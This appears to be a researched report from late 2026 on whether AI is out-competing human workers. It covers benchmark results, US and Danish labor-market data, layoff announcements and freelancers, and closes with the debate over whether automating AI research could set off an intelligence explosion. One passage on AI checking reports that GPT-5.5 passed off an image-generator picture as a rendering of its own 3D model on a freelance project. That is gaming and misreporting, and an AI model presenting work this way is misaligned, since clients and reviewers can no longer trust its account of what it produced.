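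Mistakes in these workflows can do more damage than mistakes in a document. A reviewer can discard a bad draft before it causes harm, but an agent may update the wrong customer records or send a mistaken email before anyone checks its work. A company can have a person approve every step, but then it pays for that person's time again.

### A test of generality that depends on its settings

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than the other tests to measuring generality. An agent enters a simple, unfamiliar two-dimensional game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the score depends on how many moves the agent needs compared with people. People can solve every game.

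Earlier in 2026, the leading models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. The standard set-up deletes a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model has to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record gets too long, the set-up deletes the oldest part as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when researchers let Sol keep its reasoning and summarize its history instead of losing it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

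Astra's results in September, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, were even more lopsided. The effort settings control how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning kept, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The model scored 99.9 percent this way and 62.7 percent when its reasoning was not kept. The higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

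The 99.9 percent score is more relevant to whether a machine can compete with people, because the people in ARC Prize's trials remembered their earlier thinking, and the AI products that companies sell also keep their earlier reasoning. The standard set-up is also reasonable, because it lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it.

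This does not mean Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most work. Astra got almost everything right on a test designed to measure generality but still failed about four in five freelance projects.

### Competing without being general

The results support the critics who say that AI can compete for digital work before anyone builds AGI. GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat experts on 74 percent of GDPval's tasks in February 2026, but GPT-5.5, a later model, could hardly play a game that ordinary people solve. The standard set-up understated GPT-5.5's ability, but its performance on the game would not matter to a buyer of insurance reports. The cost of using AI for a task depends on its success rate at that task, the price of an attempt and the price of a check, not on how general the AI is.

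Breadth does help the seller. Anthropic did not build one system for logos, one for sound effects and one for reports, and a single model that does all three is cheaper to develop than three separate ones. Breadth also affects what happens to workers afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues argue, much as Lovely does, that an AI able to do all current remote work could probably follow displaced workers into their next jobs. This is a prediction about a system that does not exist, since even Fable 5.2 fails at most of the projects. Still, it gives defenders of the word "AGI" a fair point, because competition for one task and competition for every task a worker might move to have very different consequences. (In November 2026 OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was already shifting.)

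People still do better than AI at projects with many files that must agree, such as a house that must look the same in the floor plan, the 3D model and every rendering. They are also better at finding out what a client wants but has not explained. They probably have an advantage in work the tests leave out, including negotiating, teaching and managing a team, though nobody has shown how large it is. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with very high scores on these tests would change how people work more than it would replace them, with workers spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

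Checking may be the most important of these for now, because AI does it badly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. But it passed 17.9 percent of projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while people passed only 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A person could discover this by opening the model in the right software, but an AI that uses such software poorly is likely to miss it. In the example where the person was cheaper, cutting the check from three hours to half an hour would save $125 per task, compared with $80 from eliminating every failure.

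## Whether people are losing work and pay to AI

AI can do some digital work more cheaply than a person without taking anyone's job, because employers may not buy it, or may use it to produce more with the same staff. To find out whether AI is already out-competing people, researchers have to look at payrolls, tax records and layoffs.

If AI is replacing workers, employment should shrink or grow more slowly in occupations whose tasks AI can do, with much less effect elsewhere. The gap should widen as models improve and be largest where firms use AI most. Output should also hold up. If an agency employs fewer copywriters but publishes as much copy, something has replaced them, since losing clients would have reduced its output. It would count against the claim if employment in the two groups of occupations rose and fell together, or if a gap between them closed once a temporary cause, such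 as high interest rates, went away.

### The workforce as a whole

American employment has nearly stopped growing, but unusually few people are losing their jobs. Employment fell by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October. The true figure for November could be a modest gain, because a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the notes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' report for October, *The Employment Situation* (2026).

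Unemployment edged down to 4 percent, partly because the labor force shrank. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. About a million fewer people were working or looking for work than a year earlier, and economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration as possible reasons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026).

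Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of payrolls, and hired 5.4 million. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Finance has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026). But professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, added 269,000 in the year to October. Only 2.6 percent of college graduates aged 25 and over were unemployed in October. If AI had already replaced office workers on a large scale, these figures would probably be much worse.

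The Budget Lab at Yale University tests the claim more directly by tracking how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should hold the jobs most at risk. After 33 months, the researchers found that the mix had stayed broadly stable, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Their update of October 14, 2026, again found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

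*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) studies individual Danish workers and workplaces by linking large surveys about chatbot use to administrative records of earnings and hours. It uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in outcomes between people who adopted chatbots and people who didn't. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and workers reported benefits, but the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, even for heavy users and early-career jobs. A summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* from the University of Chicago's business school adds that employers gave workers new responsibilities, such as overseeing AI, and that some chatbot users moved into better-paid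 occupations.

These results count against the claim that AI is out-competing workers in general, but they are weaker evidence about particular groups. Harvard economists quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) cite estimates that cheap Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007, devastating manufacturing towns. Even two million jobs over seven years is only about 24,000 a month, a fifth of the smallest monthly change the official survey can reliably detect.

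The Danish method can also understate the harm from AI. If AI lets some firms write reports more cheaply and the price of reports falls for everyone, firms without AI would suffer too, and a comparison of the two groups would miss that shared loss. Two years of chatbot use in Denmark provides little evidence about the agents of 2026.

### Productivity and the share of income that goes to workers

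Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Productivity would rise if firms used AI to produce the same output with fewer people, but it also rises when firms buy better machines of any kind, or when industries with high output per worker grow fastest. It has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The latest figure is ordinary for that period, though it is above the 1.5 percent average for 2007 to 2019.

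International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, in the same quarter. It also reports a record share for corporate profits. This year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income. Another official measure, labor's share of nonfarm business output, fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since that series began in 1947.

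Restrepo's model predicts that workers' share of income will shrink after AGI, but the American share has been falling since about 1970, when it peaked at 58 percent. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* lists the usual explanations, including cheaper computing, imports, the growth of very large and productive companies, and weaker unions. The share has fallen faster recently, and profits explain a good part of the drop. They rose 23.4 percent in a year, to 13.2 percent of domestic income, compared with an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic.

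AI may well have contributed to those profits without replacing any workers. When Nvidia earns a large profit on a chip, profits' share of income rises and labor's share falls, even if the company that bought the chip keeps all its staff.

Average hourly earnings rose 3 percent in the year to November, while prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October. The average hour of work therefore bought slightly less than before. Inflation caused that loss directly, and the figures cannot show whether competition from AI kept wages from catching up. (Hourly compensation, a broader measure, rose 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter.)

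Employment, productivity and the labor share reflect everything that happened in the economy, including immigration, interest rates, government cuts and the data center boom. To isolate AI's effect, a researcher has to compare workers who differ in their exposure to it but are otherwise as similar as possible.

### Young people in exposed jobs

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The August 2026 version uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

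Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed groups 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

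Employers caused the shortfall by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did other young workers. Base pay also differed little. Some change may not show up in pay records that leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, but so far AI seems to affect whether a young person gets the job more than what the job pays.

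Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's division of Claude use into automation and augmentation. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell more in occupations with more automation, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation. The link was weaker for people in their late twenties and mostly faded at older ages. Young people's employment did not show the same decline in occupations with more augmentation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most.

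The payroll results are compatible with the Budget Lab's. Young people in the two most exposed groups made up less than 6 percent of workers in the ADP sample. If a fifth of their jobs are missing, that is only about 1 percent of all jobs, which is easy to overlook in the national mix of occupations.

A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a bigger shortfall among office workers of all ages. It estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate is much cruder, because extending the trend from before 2020 doesn't account for a pandemic, a hiring boom or a change in interest rates. The report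 warns that AI may not explain the whole gap.

The same report found that in industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. Harvard Gazette mentions counts in which entry-level postings fell by up to 73 percent in four years, but those counts combine a general slowdown in hiring with a change in whom employers want. The change in share is a better guide to AI's effect, and it is much smaller.

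### Other explanations for the entry-level gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether other differences between occupations could explain their result. The table compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
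| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, and people looking for a first job suffer most when hiring slows. But occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The adjustment for interest rates is based on how jobs responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect on office jobs. Still, the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and then fell.

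Over-hiring during the pandemic explains the beginning of the decline better than the rest. Among young people, employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, but that gain was gone by November 2022. If firms were only correcting their earlier hiring, the decline should have stopped about there, but exposed jobs have since fallen about another 17 points. The correction was especially large in technology, where a 2022 tax change also made software developers more expensive to employ. Yet leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the result.

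Offshoring is harder to rule out. A company that can hire a junior analyst in Ohio to work from home can often hire one in another country for less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that people cannot do remotely, which suggests that offshoring does not fully explain it. However, their classification counts bookkeeping clerks among those jobs, and companies have long sent bookkeeping abroad. The test is also indirect, because the study did not count foreign hires.

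Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees made the most difference, halving the gap. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared. With all three adjustments, the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. But AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. In occupations with few graduates, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, which less-prepared graduates would not explain.

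AI alone does not easily explain the timing of the gap in the payroll data. The gap was already about 13 points by 2024, although GPT-4o, a leading model that year, did not save money on GDPval's professional tasks. SIEPR (2026), an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers date the fall in hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain to 2022, when firms had barely begun to use chatbots. Entry-level tasks may have been easier to automate than the expert tasks in GDPval, and some employers may have held off hiring because they expected better models, but something other than AI probably opened part of the gap.

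The gap may also be smaller nationally. ADP's customers in the study are mostly larger firms, with more exposed occupations than average. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources showed similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differed in education, health care and public administration, where the household survey showed that exposed jobs for young people had grown faster than others. Young people who could not find work in finance may have found it in health care. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey also account for some of the difference between the sources.

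For entry-level office staff, the evidence is closer to what we would expect if AI were out-competing workers. The gap follows automation, has grown as models improved, and is wider in states that use more AI. It is largest in white-collar industries, but its size depends heavily on the data and adjustments used. Payroll records do not measure output, so they cannot show whether firms are producing the same work with fewer junior staff or doing less work.

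If employers stop hiring juniors, they will eventually run short of experienced people. EconoTimes reports that the economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior leaders would come from. According to the same article, Jason Furman, who used to head the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that its staff of roughly 35 did. But Casey Mulligan, a former chief economist there, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had increased demand for economists.

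### Companies that credit AI for layoffs

Some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for job cuts. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), from a German investor site, reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 of the cuts they announced in November 2026, or 28 percent, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year.

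These are announced cuts, which some companies spread over years or make by not replacing people who leave. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Even if every cut that companies blamed on AI had led to a layoff, the total would be about 13,000 a month, less than 1 percent of the 1.6 million layoffs American employers make in a typical month.

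Announced job cuts for all reasons were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025. But more than half of the drop came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92 percent from an exceptionally high level in 2025. Cuts in the technology industry rose by 16 percent.

A company has a reason to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, which critics call "AI-washing". Investors are likely to prefer hearing that a firm is automating than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many people in 2021. But a company that fears a public backlash has a reason to play down AI's role. The monthly numbers also vary far more than the technology does. Employers cited AI for 3,462 cuts in August and six times as many in November, according to *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026) from the Swedish business site Realtid. A few large announcements can account for a change like that.

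In November, companies outside the technology industry also cited AI as a reason for job cuts. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, more than in any earlier month on record, including November 2008.

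Employers have less to gain from impressing investors when they answer a survey like the one the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran. Among service firms that use AI, 4 percent said they had laid people off because of it in the past six months, up from 1 percent a year earlier. About 15 percent of all service firms said they had hired fewer people because of AI, and 34 percent of those using AI were retraining staff. No manufacturers reported AI layoffs. The percentages are rough because managers have to guess what they would have done without AI, but like the payroll data, they show an effect mainly on hiring. Realtid reports that TRR, a Swedish organization that helps laid-off office workers, looked at about 50,000 of them and saw no sign that AI was causing a growing share of dismissals.

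AI could cause more layoffs later even if it is causing few now. Lichtenberg reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect displacement to have a larger effect after 2027. They note that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. A healthy economy could therefore be hiding some of AI's effect. One of the economists, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers during the transition. The argument from history is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test until the next recession, when many other things will also be destroying jobs.

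The writer Richard Hanania suggests that the job market may be calm partly because managers keep employees whose reports AI could write. Managers may like having staff to boss around, want someone to share the blame, or feel bad about firing people. If so, freelancers are in a weaker position than employees, because clients can stop buying their work without giving a reason.

### Freelancers

Freelancers could lose work to AI well before employees do, because a client can switch to AI by not posting the next project, with no severance pay, reorganization or announcement. Freelancers also sell the digital work that buyers can most easily compare, task by task, with a machine's. The best agent now succeeds on about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

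Official statistics are poorly suited to detecting lost work among the self-employed. The government's survey of employers excludes self-employed people whose businesses are not incorporated. Its household survey includes them but counts anyone who did any paid work during the survey week as employed, so an illustrator who has gone from ten clients to one is still counted. The ADP study covers only employees, and Challenger's count covers only job cuts that employers announce.

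The shift in freelance demand that OpenAI and Upwork reported is what one would expect if AI were taking some of the work. But demand can shift without shrinking, for example from writing product descriptions to correcting AI-written ones. Both companies have an interest in an optimistic account, since OpenAI sells the tools and Upwork earns money from freelance projects.

None of this shows whether freelancers as a group are earning less. To find out, researchers would need to track the same people's income before and after a major model release, and compare those who do work AI handles well, such as short reports, with those who do work it handles badly, such as 3D models that must match a floor plan. They would also have to include people who quit, because if the lower-earning half of a platform's translators left, the average earnings of the rest could rise even as the occupation collapsed.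 Clients' total spending would matter too. If spending on translation fell but the amount translated did not, that would be strong evidence that machines had taken the work.

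## Whether automating AI research would create a sharp break

Many people who expect a sudden change think AI researchers' jobs matter most. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so automating their work would barely affect labor statistics. But an AI that did this work would be building its own successors, and each might do it better and faster than the one before.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use a better model almost immediately, while new chips and data centers take years.

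### How the feedback loop works

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips. Its software efficiency is the amount of useful work it gets out of them, so doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many copies of its AI researcher. Efficiency depends on cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Let each doubling of cumulative effort produce r doublings of efficiency. A low r means that good ideas quickly become hard to find.

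Once AI supplies all the research effort, the pace of progress depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the effort needed for each doubling of efficiency. At r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much effort as the last, but the number of AI researchers has also doubled. Every doubling therefore takes the same time, and efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. At r = 2, each doubling needs only about 1.41 times as much effort as the last, so the doubled workforce finishes it in about 0.71 times as long. At r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort and takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

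The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues give as the recent pace for training efficiency. Ten doublings are about a thousandfold gain.

| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 384 years |
| 0.9 | 2.16 times | 1.08 times | 65 months |
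| 1 | 2 times | The same | 45 months |
| 1.1 | 1.88 times | 0.94 times | 34 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 15 months |

In this model r = 1 is a true threshold, because progress keeps speeding up on one side of it and keeps slowing down on the other. Yet a company could cross it without noticing. After a year, efficiency would have risen about sixfold at r = 0.9 and sevenfold at r = 1.1. A sharp break needs r to be well above 1. (Taken literally, r = 2 leads to infinite efficiency in a little over 15 months. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those are.)

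Full automation might also bring a one-time jump that does not depend on r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. If an automated researcher uses 500,000 tokens in a working day, that is enough for 20 million automated researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to use all of that capacity for research.

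### Estimates of r

The main estimates of whether automated AI research would speed itself up come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and a value above 1 means the feedback loop accelerates. But the 90 percent ranges were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last rules out a loop that fades.

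Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which is a rough measure. Computing power was also growing fast in those years, and some of the progress they credited to ideas may have come from that growth. That would make their r too high for a company with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates of r leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make those estimates too low.

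Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Their calculation is generous in using an average from Ho and Whitfill in which doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, since they also warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years, which is still faster than most legislatures could respond.

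These estimates describe a company in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude that the loop probably does not sustain itself yet. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and that each point makes AI research about 9 percent more productive. The 1 percent gain therefore produces about 0.6 percent more research, which raises efficiency by another 0.6 percent, then 0.35 percent, and so on until the gains die away. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would need to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

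The 9 percent figure is the weakest part of this, since it relies on engineers' reports of how much faster they feel they work with AI. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

### Whether experiments hold everything back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Twenty million automated researchers sharing the same hardware as before might spend most of their time waiting for it.

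Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how serious this is, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they fit two models that give opposite answers. In the baseline model, companies can easily substitute researchers for computing, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. The other model accounts for experiments that must grow along with the largest models. In that model, companies need researchers and computing in nearly fixed proportions, so adding only researchers achieves almost nothing.

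The disagreement is about whether small experiments predict what will work in a huge model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that better methods might let them extrapolate more. They also list other frictions, such as training runs that can take three months or more.

People may also keep doing some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a laboratory with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, in which AI never takes over every research task and each task depends on the others. As in the accounts example, if people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most ten times faster. That would be an enormous change, but the speed-up would level off.

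Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for progress to level off, which they call a growth spurt. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software. If a piece of code already runs at 50 percent of its maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then speed up for a while and stall until AI learned to improve the other parts.

### What the companies have measured

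OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often coding agents finish researchers' tasks without help. Success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may account for only part of the rise.

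Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent for launching one, and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

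Even a high success rate can produce only a modest speed-up. If agents did 46 percent of a researcher's work instantly and with no need for checking, but did none of the rest, the researcher would finish the work about 1.9 times as fast. The laboratory's progress would speed up by less than that if a shortage of chips were already delaying experiments.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey that posed a hypothetical tradeoff to 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months.

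People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

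If AI were already accelerating progress dramatically, OpenAI's models should be improving much faster than before. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch AI index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The difference is small, and the two figures cover different periods.

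Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), which covers the company's October report. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

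At the end of November, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping to build its successors. This need not contradict the October report, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model without making progress faster. Computers, for example, have helped engineers design better computers for decades. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen later data, but his remark is weaker evidence than the measurements his company had published a month earlier.

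### A test of research judgment

Writing code is only part of research. Somebody also has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the experimental side of taste on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model being tested designs the experiments, and a separate AI that stays the same throughout writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compares each model with the best human attempt on each problem.

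Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match their results with less than half the computing time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final results improved much more steadily. The quality of a model's best solution, however long it took to find, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models match an expert's result much sooner, but they don't surpass it by much more than the old trend would predict.

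Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI search the literature to judge how original 540 of the models' solutions were. It found none with a previously unpublished component, but the human experts' solutions contained none either. About 8 percent of the experts' solutions significantly altered a known method, and the rest tuned or combined existing ones. The test may be too short for anyone to invent something.

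The problems are also easier than real research because they come with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, which is harder to measure because experts disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark from researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals for safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers only 77 percent of the time.

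Better taste weakens the objection about computing power, since a laboratory that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn added their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that if AI directed every experiment, the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range. But if a third of research spending still went to human researchers, and experiments took more than about 30 percent, the loop would not sustain itself at all. Recent laboratories probably fit that description, since Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models and that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. So removing people from the process almost completely may matter more than making AI somewhat better at the part it already does.

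### Forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. Mathematics is a good precedent for the parts of AI research that a computer can check, but a weaker one for ideas that take a three-month training run to test.

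Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He gave both estimates in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil is the more cautious of the two, but he still takes seriously the possibility of such an event within about two years.

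Forecasts depend heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. Chan and colleagues extend METR's recent trend in task length and tentatively expect AI to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks, and that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. He writes that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. These figures cover only four months, but they measure the work in question directly.

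The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model of AI progress that includes an assumption about how fast AI systems' research taste improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn replace that one assumption with the TasteVal trend, the model's median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend will continue and that the kinds of taste they did not test are improving just as quickly.

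### A break without general intelligence

Chan and colleagues think that AI may automate AI research before most other work, because the research is digital, has unusually good data, produces many results that a computer can check, and is done by the same companies that build the AI. An AI could then transform its own field while it was still bad at many others. Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal but completed only about one in five freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

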